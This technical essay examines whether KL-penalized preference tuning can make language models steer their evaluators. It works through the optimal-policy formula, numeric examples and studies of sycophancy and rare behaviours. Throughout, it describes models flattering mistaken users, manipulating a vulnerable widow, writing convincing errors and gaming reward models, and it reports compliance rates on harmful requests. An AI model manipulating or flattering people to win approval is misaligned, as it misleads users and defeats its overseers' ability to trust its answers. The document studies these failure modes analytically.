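# Support-Limited Selection in KL-Bounded Fine-Tuning of Language Models

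## The argument that light tuning cannot teach manipulation

Support-limited selection is a hypothesis about what happens when developers turn a language model into a chat assistant. They start with a model that predicts text and tune it until people approve of its answers. Throughout the tuning, they penalize statistical drift from the original model. According to the hypothesis, this tuning changes how often the model gives its existing answers but adds no new ones. This leads to a reassuring argument that if a model of human text seldom or never manipulates whoever is judging it, light tuning for approval should not make it manipulative. The argument is a reply to an older worry about machines that answer questions.

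### From predicting text to earning approval

A language model assigns a probability to every text that its vocabulary can form. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A pretrained model, or base model, has learned these probabilities only by predicting existing text, much of it from the web. If it is asked the same question a thousand times, it gives a range of answers, some right, some wrong and some irrelevant.

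Preference tuning shifts that spread toward answers people like. Developers usually start by training the model on example conversations so that it follows instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and gives any answer a single score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The evaluator is whoever or whatever does the scoring, which can be a paid rater, a user, or the reward model standing in for them.

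If only the score counted, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Real training runs do move toward this. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The model ended up repeating the word as often as it could, even though one mention earned the full reward.

To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

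average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The reference model is a frozen model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from it, and the coefficient β sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalized. A small β penalizes divergence lightly and so permits stronger optimization. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations as of 2026 use such a penalty. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from the earlier step, not the pretrained one.

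KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer is under the policy than under the reference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. Suppose the reference model has only two possible answers, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and tuning moves the policy to an even split. Answer A is now 0.5/0.9 times as likely as before, and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.59. Answer B is five times as likely, with logarithm 1.61. The policy gives each answer half the time, so the divergence is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61, or 0.51 nats. The divergences for other policies are as follows.

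| Probability of A | Probability of B | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.30 |

Dropping the rare answer altogether produces a KL divergence of about a tenth of a nat, while making it the only answer produces more than twenty times as much. As Lambert explains, the penalty is generally large where the policy puts substantial probability on answers to which the reference gave little. Swapping the two models in the formula changes the divergence for the even split from 0.51 nats to 0.37, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance". If the reference gave B a probability of exactly zero, any use of B would make the divergence infinite.

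A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so developers estimate the KL divergence. They sample many answers from the policy, compute each answer's total log-probability under both models, and average the differences between the two totals.

### The oracle that returns the top-scoring answer

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, a system that does nothing except answer questions. They concluded that restricting a powerful system in this way still presents considerable safety challenges.

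Suppose an oracle searches every possible text and returns the one its evaluator would score highest. Correctness affects the score only through the evaluator's reaction. Say the best honest answer to a hard medical question would get 8 out of 10, because it hedges and the evaluator wanted certainty. There are very probably texts that would get a 9 or a 10 by other means, such as a false answer with a persuasive case behind it or an appeal to one of the evaluator's fears. A thorough enough search will find one of them. This will happen even if the oracle has no hostility and no plans beyond the question, as long as the evaluator's judgment has a weakness and the search is wide enough to reach it.

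The resulting text is an evaluator-steering answer, which scores well because of its effect on the evaluator's judgment and not because it is correct or useful. A wider search makes this worry worse, because the facts limit what an honest answer can offer but not what a dishonest one can.

### Three premises against the worry

A tuned chat model does not search every possible text. It starts from patterns in human writing and moves a limited way from them, and this difference is the basis of the reply to the oracle worry:

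1. The tuned model stays within a small KL divergence of the pretrained model.
2. A model that close can only change the frequency of what the pretrained model already does.
3. A model of human text rarely or never gives evaluator-steering answers.

Therefore tuning for approval will not produce evaluator-steering answers to a degree that matters.

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "rarely or never". If the pretrained model never gives such answers, the conclusion follows, because changing the frequency of existing answers cannot raise a probability of zero. But a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so "never" is implausible. If the model gives such answers rarely, the conclusion depends on how rare they are and how much selection can raise their frequency, which can't be worked out without a number for "small" in the first premise.

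Until recently, the first premise was close to the common view of how language models are trained. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), a paper critical of relying on the penalty, describes all cutting-edge language models as regularized by KL toward a purely predictive model. But the reference is usually an instruction-tuned model, so the penalty does not count any divergence from the pretrained model that built up before the last training step began. A developer can therefore measure a small KL even when the model has diverged further from the pretrained model.

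The other correction is that many current recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10*, from a course that accompanies the textbook. In these recipes, a program checks the answers and there is no reward model. The developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 removed the term to speed up improvement, and the recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's group tried a small penalty while training an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group set β to zero.

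The first premise can hold even without a KL penalty. Lambert also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close in KL to the starting model, out of the many that would earn a high reward. He links the decline of the penalty to rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models are. The penalty is still standard in training on human approval, which is the case the argument is about. For a model trained mainly on long agent tasks, someone would have to measure the divergence before relying on the premise.

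Versions of the second premise appear in published work. Lambert describes the ideal result of penalized tuning as a shift of probability toward high-reward answers within the reference's "support", meaning the answers to which the reference gives a probability above zero. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss a similar idea, the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, named after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of preference tuning. On this hypothesis, the tuned model is still a predictor of text, and tuning has only fixed a condition for its predictions, much as if every prompt now began with a note that a helpful answer follows. The alternative is that training has produced something else, such as an agent with aims. They leave the question open because it is very hard to know whether the tuned model is still well described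 as a predictor.

The third premise is an empirical claim about what pretrained models write. Its plausibility depends on how much one counts as steering.

### Three grades of steering

The mildest form of manipulation is agreeing with a mistaken user. People tend to like answers that confirm what they think, so an answer can gain approval by endorsing an error. The model needs only the user's opinion, which is often in the prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and rolled back on April 28. The updated model validated nearly anything. When a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied that this was incredibly powerful. The training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

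A more serious grade is the convincing error, an answer that is wrong in a way the evaluator will probably miss. An example is a ten-line proof with one false step in the seventh line, written for a rater who looks at the layout and the last line. Lambert lists something similar among the typical signs of over-optimization, mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in a badly wrong answer. Answers of this grade exploit what evaluators in general check and skip, and do not depend on who is reading.

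Targeted manipulation does depend on that. Suppose a widow mentions that her children have stopped calling, then asks whether she should move to be near them. The answer she would rate highest might tell her that her family has let her down and that the assistant is the one who understands her. Such an answer requires facts about one vulnerable person and a good guess about what will sway her, and most other readers would find it repellent. It is probably much rarer than agreement in a model of ordinary human text. The third premise could therefore be roughly right about targeted manipulation but plainly wrong about agreement, so any verdict on the argument has to specify which grade of manipulation it covers.

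None of the grades requires intent. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question. Nine are correct but clumsy, and one is fluent but wrong because of an ordinary slip of the kind human writers make. A hurried rater prefers the fluent one. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, would return it, and preference tuning would make answers like it more frequent. The steering comes from the choice among answers. Nobody planned to mislead the rater, and nothing in the model needs to represent the rater.

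Scoring can also select for intent, or at least for text that reads as if someone had it. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model that is rewarded when people find its images beautiful. The model might come to aim at beauty in general, learn what this particular rater finds beautiful, or predict a sycophantic human who wants the rater's approval, and all three would earn equally high reward. Similarly, a reward for helpfulness fits both a very helpful AI and an AI that is pretending to be helpful. Evaluators see only the answers, and both AIs may give the same answers to the training prompts.

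The third premise is about the effect of answers on readers, and an answer can have a manipulative effect without any intent behind it. Pointing out that a pretrained model has no plans and no stake in its ratings therefore does not help defend the premise.

### What closeness to human text is good for

In 2022, researchers disagreed about how much the starting model matters. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about tuning a language model. They treated the original model as the prior, meaning the beliefs one starts with in Bayesian inference, and the reward as the evidence used to update it. On this view, the KL penalty helps define the goal as well as keeping training stable.

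Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed preference tuning, broadly agreed with this perspective when Korbak presented it online, but he did not share its regard for the original distribution. In his view, a model should often converge on the single answer that looks best given its beliefs, and anyone who wants ten different drafts should build variety into the reward. He thought the way forward was to capture more accurately what people care about and then optimize that. Staying close to the original distribution felt to him like "more of a hack". He did see practical uses for the penalty, which keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. More speculatively, he thought it might also help a human overseer of limited ability keep up.

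Korbak tentatively suggested in reply that being grounded in the knowledge, reasoning and values of web text may have inherent value, and that web text might already be approximately aligned with human preferences, so that tuning only has to make small changes. The reward model would then need to be accurate only on text that resembles web text, which is much easier than judging arbitrary text. In a later reply to a commenter who asked about models that use search engines and other tools, he narrowed the idea. He suggested that closeness to web text may be only a means to an end for a system that makes decisions and acts in the world, but may be worth having for itself in an "oracle-type conversational AI", which stores knowledge and reasons with common sense.

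Another participant objected to Christiano on different grounds. Optimizing what one really cares about requires that people can eventually give good feedback on matters as complex as whether a model is telling the truth, and this commenter did not expect they ever would. On this view, staying close to existing data is an important protection against over-optimizing bad feedback, and would remain so however far the methods advance.

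The last position is closer to Christiano's than it looks, because in both the penalty keeps the policy from optimizing past what a fallible evaluator can reliably judge. They differ on how long the penalty will be needed, which depends on how good feedback can get. The more pessimistic view fits the oracle worry better, because that worry is about an evaluator whose mistakes nobody has removed.

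None of the three said that closeness rules out manipulation. Korbak's suggestion is nearest to the third premise but weaker. Text can approximately match human preferences and still contain a lot of flattery and confident error, which a careless evaluator would reward. Protection against bad feedback is also a matter of degree. It holds as long as answers that deserve a low score but get a high one are rare to begin with, and the penalty is strong enough for that particular reward to keep them rare.

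## How a KL penalty reweights the answers a model already gives

The argument's second premise, that a model close to its reference can only change how often it gives its existing answers, has an exact mathematical version. Suppose training could adjust each answer's probability separately, and continued until no change would improve the penalized objective. Each answer's probability would then be its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends only on β and that answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

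### The formula for the best policy

For an answer y to some prompt, let ref(y) be its probability under the reference model and r(y) its reward, or score. The policy that maximizes the objective gives y the probability

best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this from one fact, that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

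r(y) = β log(best(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z.

Now take any policy, average both sides over its answers, and subtract β times its KL divergence from the reference. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference) = β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ best).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, so a policy can improve only by reducing its KL divergence from the best policy. Its objective falls short of the maximum by exactly β times that divergence. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this fact to design a training method.

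*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. At the optimum, an answer's reward minus β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability changed is the same for every answer. If this value were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability toward the higher one would improve the objective. Dymetman traces the formula back through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it.

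Only differences in reward matter, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies each answer's weight and Z by the same factor, which cancels out. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a reported β means little without the scale of the rewards. For any two answers, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp(difference in reward/β). If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same, as *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves for a simplified model of training.

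Suppose a model writes nine correct proofs for every proof with a convincing but false step, and the rater never notices the false step and scores both kinds equally. Tuning will make both kinds more common relative to answers that look bad, but the ratio between them will stay at nine to one. The flawed proofs will gain on the correct ones only if they score higher, for example because skipping a difficulty makes them easier to read.

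### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which is why Korbak, Perez and Buckley could treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here the hypotheses are the possible answers, and exp(r(y)/β) serves as the probability of the evidence given answer y. The rewards must never be positive for this factor to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them can ensure that.

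In one example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the factor is that probability itself, so the best policy is the original model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

Rejection sampling can also produce the best policy's answers, without any training. It draws an answer from the reference model, keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − top reward)/β), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The kept answers follow the formula exactly. Because this procedure only filters the reference model's answers, it can't produce one that the reference model never gives. The formula has the same limit because it multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor, so a probability of zero stays zero. Likewise, in Bayesian inference, a hypothesis with zero prior probability still has zero probability after any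 evidence.

How reassuring this is depends on what counts as evidence, and here only the evaluator's approval does. Korbak and his co-authors distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If the evaluator rewards manipulation, the target contains more manipulation than the reference model did, and better training would only match that target more closely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it compares the variety of a tuned model's answers with that of human answers. More data can remove some of the difference under suitable conditions, but the rest comes from the objective and remains.

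### Four answers to a mistaken user

Suppose a user has the flu, believes that antibiotics will cure it, and asks how to get a doctor to prescribe some. The reference model has four possible answers. It may simply say that antibiotics do not work on flu, or add the reason, or add both the reason and advice on what does help. One time in a hundred, it tells the user that doctors who refuse antibiotics do not take patients seriously and that the user is right to trust their instincts. The evaluator likes this last answer best. The formula gives these probabilities:

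| Answer | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare correction | 0 | 60% | 37.7% | 9.5% | 0.04% |
| Correction with a reason | 0.5 | 25% | 25.9% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| Correction with a reason and advice | 1 | 14% | 23.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% |
| Manipulative endorsement | 3 | 1% | 12.6% | 63.5% | 99.4% |
| KL divergence from the reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.28 | 2.40 | 4.55 |

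At β = 1, the factors exp(0), exp(0.5), exp(1) and exp(3) are 1, 1.65, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying them by the base rates gives 0.600, 0.412, 0.381 and 0.201, which add up to 1.594. The manipulative answer's new probability is 0.201/1.594, or about 13%. Halving β squares each factor, so the manipulative answer's factor grows from 20 to 403 and its probability rises from about 13% to about 64%.

The manipulative answer becomes 13 times as common with a KL divergence of only 0.28 nats. About one user in eight would now get the manipulative answer, though a developer might well call that divergence small. At β = 0.25, the model gives almost no other answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version of this result for training with verifiable rewards. If the top reward exceeds the next one by a large enough multiple of β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability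 on a single strategy, despite the penalty.

As β falls, the best honest answer, the correction with a reason and advice, first becomes more common and then less common. An answer gains probability only while its reward is above the policy's current average. At β = 1 the average is 0.75, below this answer's reward of 1. By β = 0.5 the manipulative answer has raised the average to 2.12 and is displacing the honest answer.

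If the manipulative answer instead has a base rate of one in a billion, and the rest of its 1% goes to the bare correction, its probability rises to about 14 in a billion at β = 1 and about 174 in a billion, or roughly one in six million, at β = 0.5. Even at 174 times its base rate, the answer will almost never appear. The same rewards and the same β that lead to a manipulative model when the base rate is 1% therefore don't do so when it is one in a billion. A low base rate is not absolute protection, because the formula would still bring this answer up to half of all answers at a β of about 0.107.

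### Which behaviors grow

Real models have far too many answers to list in a table, but a rule about averages can predict which kinds of answer will become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive such a rule and apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. (In their paper β stands for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so a larger β there means stronger optimization.)

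Under weak optimization, a behavior's frequency changes in proportion to its covariance with reward under the reference model. The covariance is positive when answers that show the behavior tend to score above average. For a behavior that an answer either shows or does not, with base rate p, the rule becomes

change in frequency ≈ p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the behavior − average reward without it) / β.

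In the four-answer example, the manipulative answer's reward is 3 and the others average 0.27, so the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 2.73, or 0.027. At β = 10, the straight-line rule predicts a rise from 1% to 1.27%, and the exact formula gives 1.31%. At β = 1, the rule predicts 3.7%, but the exact formula gives 12.6%. The rule fails there because the exact formula depends exponentially on the reward. Shapira and colleagues also give a rule that is exact for any strength of optimization. It uses the covariance with exp(reward/β), divided by Z.

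The factor p × (1 − p) measures how much the model's answers vary. It is largest when half the answers show the behavior, and zero when all or none do. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, selection has almost nothing to amplify. A biased reward can amplify agreement much more when the model agrees with the user in 30 answers out of 100. The variation must also correlate with reward. If agreeing and correcting answers score the same on average, weak optimization will not change the balance between them.

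Some training on human approval seems to stay in the range where such approximations work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Small policy changes should produce this relationship, since they change the reward in proportion to their size and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of their size. But a policy that changes little on average can still change a lot on some prompts.

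### How a few high scores can reverse the direction

Weak optimization responds to average rewards, but stronger optimization depends increasingly on the highest ones, which can favor a different behavior. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a behavior becomes more common at first and then less common, because a few answers without it have extremely high rewards. The reverse is more worrying for safety, because a behavior that becomes rarer under weak optimization could become more common under stronger optimization.

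Suppose half of a model's answers correct a mistaken user, and each of these gets a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user. Of the agreeing answers, 99 in 100 are clumsy and get 0, and the remaining one is skillful flattery and gets 5. Agreeing answers therefore average 0.05, compared with 1 for correcting answers, so by the weak-optimization rule, agreement should decline. It falls from 50% to 40% at β = 2, but rises to 48% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.5, where nearly all of it is skillful flattery. Testing only the lightly tuned model, at β = 2, would show a drop in sycophancy and miss the increase under stronger tuning.

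Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule. Each answer has a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Shapira and colleagues show that if no two answers tie for the top score, a behavior's frequency changes by n times its covariance with the rank raised to the power n − 1. When n is large, this power is close to zero for all but the top-ranked answers. The result describes best-of-n sampling exactly and, unlike the formula for penalized training, requires no assumption about how well an algorithm has optimized its objective.

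Best-of-n uses only the ranking of rewards, so the size of a reward gap makes no difference. In the antibiotics example, it returns the manipulative answer whenever that answer appears among the n draws, which happens 15% of the time with 16 draws and 63% of the time with 100. Drawing more answers also moves best-of-n further from the reference model in KL. Raising the manipulative answer's reward from 3 to 300 would not change these percentages, but in penalized training at β = 1 it would make the answer almost certain. In best-of-n, the direction of change can also reverse as n grows. In the flattery example, agreement falls from 50% to about 4% with 8 draws, then rises to 63% with 200.

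### How often reward models favor agreement

Selection needs a reward that favors the behavior, and in preference tuning the reward comes from human comparisons. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Shapira and colleagues show that if this assumption holds and data are unlimited, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, are positive.

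Even if raters favor agreement in most comparisons, its average log-odds of beating a correction can be negative. Suppose 95 in 100 agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other five are so bad that each wins only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement in 57% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because the log-odds for the five bad answers are so low.

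Raters might favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, since that person is most likely to hold the belief expressed in the prompt.

One experiment measured how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions with known answers and adding a sign of the user's mistaken view. One prompt asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the user thinks it can but isn't sure. In others, the user challenges a correct answer by asking whether the model is sure. Each prompt had 64 answers generated under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion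 parameters, scored all 128 answers.

On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. It was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer.

They then tested whether these averages predict the direction of change. They divided the prompts by whether the average score favored agreement or correction, and applied best-of-n to ordinary answers from a different, instruction-tuned model. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the scores had favored agreement, and less often where they had favored correction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the prediction came from one set of answers and held for answers from another model. The reversal in the flattery example is possible in principle, but it did not dominate either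 group of prompts.

A version of the instruction-tuned model trained further with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts, though this result comes from one pair of models. The reward models favored correction on most prompts, so counting prompts would not have predicted this result. The covariance rule allows for it because the overall change also depends on the size of each reward gap and how much the model's answers vary.

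The 64 agreeing answers were written on instruction, so they don't show how often a model would agree without it. A model that corrects the user 999 times in 1,000 would still produce 64 agreeing answers when instructed to. The experiment measures the reward gap but not the base rate, so it does not test the third premise, which is about how often a model of human text gives evaluator-steering answers. The best-of-n test did use uninstructed answers, but they came from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Shapira and colleagues also note that the two instructions may have produced different styles. Some of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone or less hedging, and they did not control for length.

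Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that would keep tuning from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer when the user is wrong. In the antibiotics example at β = 1, the same calculation subtracts 2.66 from the manipulative answer's reward of 3, which keeps that answer's probability at 1%. The correction requires a detector for agreement, and optimization may exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the evaluator's. The paper does not test the correction in training, but it cites earlier work in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

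### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the probability of every answer to every prompt can be adjusted separately. A real model computes all its probabilities from one set of parameters, and Korbak and his co-authors acknowledge that there may be no setting of those parameters that matches the best policy exactly. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) reports the same problem with a refined KL penalty, which was meant to preserve the variety of a model's correct answers without holding back accuracy. The penalty could not do this perfectly because changing the probability of one text affects the probabilities of others. Training on one prompt can therefore change the model's behavior on another in ways the formula does not predict when applied to each prompt separately.

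Training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and progress can be very slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this happens when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the starting model is likely to produce, even if it ranks them all correctly. The minimum time for a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. An answer with a base rate of one in a billion adds almost nothing to this variance unless its reward is enormous. Training also directly reinforces only the answers it samples, and it will probably never sample that one. The formula can therefore overstate what selection alone achieves for very rare answers in a real run.

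The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined common ways of estimating the KL divergence and applying it during training. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, provided the training answers come from the current policy. Adding the same log-ratio to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, gives a gradient that averages zero, so a developer could set β to 0.1 and have no effective penalty. The version in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, does not optimize the stated objective either, although training with it stayed stable.

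Shah and colleagues tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the correct version gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. The standard recipe for training on human approval subtracts its penalty from the reward, but for other recipes, the formula's prediction at a given β may describe a policy that the training was never moving toward.

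## What support means when every text has some probability

The formula for the best policy keeps a probability of zero at zero, and the argument's second premise depends on this. But a language model gives no text a probability of exactly zero. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Because e to any finite power is positive, every token gets a positive probability, and so does every finite text. A token that scores 20 points below the highest-scoring token still has a probability of up to about two in a billion.

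A language model's nominal support, the set of all answers with a probability above zero, contains nearly every text. The second premise, read literally, is therefore true of any tuned model and rules nothing out. For example, if a model that almost never flatters users is tuned until it flatters all of them, the tuning has still only "reweighted" the original model's answers.

### Cut-offs and thresholds

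Some developers do set the probability of some tokens to exactly zero when they generate text. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95, for example, keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. If "Absolutely" has a 1% chance of being the first token in a reply to a mistaken user, but more likely tokens already account for 95%, the reply can't open with "Absolutely". But the cut-off applies to one token at a time, so the reply could still open with "That's a fair question" and go on to endorse the mistake, as long as each token is likely enough to be kept when it is chosen. Training can also make a discarded token likely enough to be kept.

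A more useful definition sets a threshold. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on tasks with checkable answers. They call a question accessible to a model if the probability of a correct answer exceeds a stated level. In practice, they sample n answers and count the question as part of the model's "empirical support" if at least one is correct. The same approach works for any recognizable behavior. A behavior with base rate p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, the chance is 1% with 100 samples, 63% with 10,000 and 95% with 30,000.

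Whether a model appears safe can depend on how many answers are sampled. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-tuned models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74%. So a claim that a model "never" does something should specify a rate. For preference tuning, the relevant rate depends on how many answers are sampled during training. In a run that samples a million answers, a one-in-10,000 behavior would appear about 100 times.

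### One flattering reply and flattery in general

Suppose a user shares a mediocre poem and the model replies with 100 tokens of praise. If each token had a probability of one half, that exact reply would have a probability of about one in 10^30. Yet the same model might praise mediocre poems 30% of the time.

Both can be true because so many different texts are flattering. If every flattering reply were as unlikely as this one, about 4 × 10^29 of them would add up to the three in ten. There are more than enough texts for that. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, can form about 10^47 different ten-token sequences. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the probability of a behavior as the sum of the probabilities of all possible completions that show it.

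Whether a manipulative reply from a tuned model is new behavior depends on the total probability that the pretrained model gave to all replies that manipulate in that way. This total also determines how much KL divergence is needed to make the behavior common. The pretrained model would almost never have written the reply's exact words, but that doesn't make the behavior new, because an honest reply of the same length may be equally improbable.

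In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how readily models give dangerous chemical instructions. For most of their experiments they computed the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but misses sentences that list the same ingredients in a different order. In a smaller experiment they therefore sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a telltale keyword.

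The total still depends on how broadly one defines the behavior. A model might praise a bad poem in 30% of replies, compare its author to Keats in one reply in 10,000, and advise the author to quit a job and write full time in one in a billion. Researchers could therefore make training appear to have created a new behavior by narrowing the definition until the base rate is close to zero, or to have only selected an existing one by widening it until the base rate is high. To test this fairly, they have to fix the definition before looking at the tuned model.

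### The same behavior on different prompts

Base rates also vary enormously with the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the target models. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 5-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but a 1.5-in-1,000 chance, 300 million times as high, when asked for ways to belittle someone based on their gender.

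That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, and the lower figure is far too small to check by direct sampling. But direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer draws. All the models in this experiment were instruction-tuned. A pretrained model probably depends on its prompt even more, because it continues whatever kind of text comes first, so it would likely finish a half-written letter from a con artist.

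The third premise, that a model of human text rarely or never steers its evaluator, must therefore specify a set of prompts as well as a rate. Suppose a model flatters once in a billion answers on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and half the time on the remaining one. A tester who tries a typical prompt will see no flattery. But the average rate across all the prompts is about one in 2,000, so training on the full set would soon produce flattering answers to reward.

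### Questions gained and lost in "The Invisible Leash"

Wu and colleagues used their definition to ask whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model access to new solutions. Their main comparisons start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which they call the base model. It had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers, so it is a reference model, not a pretrained one. They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers per mathematics question from the models before and after training, 1,024 or 2,048 per question for most other subjects, and up to 16,384 for the Reasoning Gym puzzles.

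For one of the tuned models, ProRL-1.5B-v2, they compared 3,404 questions:

| | Tuned model solved it | Tuned model never solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Reference model never solved it | 48 | 793 |

The tuned model gained 48 questions and lost 175. Losses outnumbered gains for all eight tuned models, although the margin was small for some. But the tuned models became much more reliable on a single attempt. On one puzzle, which asks for a valid coloring of a 20-node graph, an earlier version of ProRL changed as follows.

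| Attempts per question | Solved by the reference model | Solved by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 88% |
| 16 | 4% | 100% |
| 256 | 29% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 90% | 100% |

With a few attempts per question, training seems to have created an ability from nothing. With thousands, nearly all of it was there before.

The 48 gained questions do not prove that training reached anything new, because the reference model may have had a low success rate on them that the samples missed. A model that fails 2,048 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about one in 700. Of the 48 questions, 39 were outside mathematics, where the sampling budgets were smaller.

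The losses are harder to explain by selection alone. Wu and colleagues prove that if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, ideal penalized training cannot lower the success rate on any question. Chance would remove some questions from the sample, but it should add about as many. So actual training did something besides ideal selection. One possible cause is spillover between questions, which all share one set of parameters.

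Lucky guesses may account for some of the losses. The checks often cover only the final answer, and answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model whose wrong answers vary widely may produce the right number by chance in 8,192 attempts. The tuned models' final answers were less varied, which makes a lucky guess less likely. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even infrequent false acceptances can matter with so many attempts.

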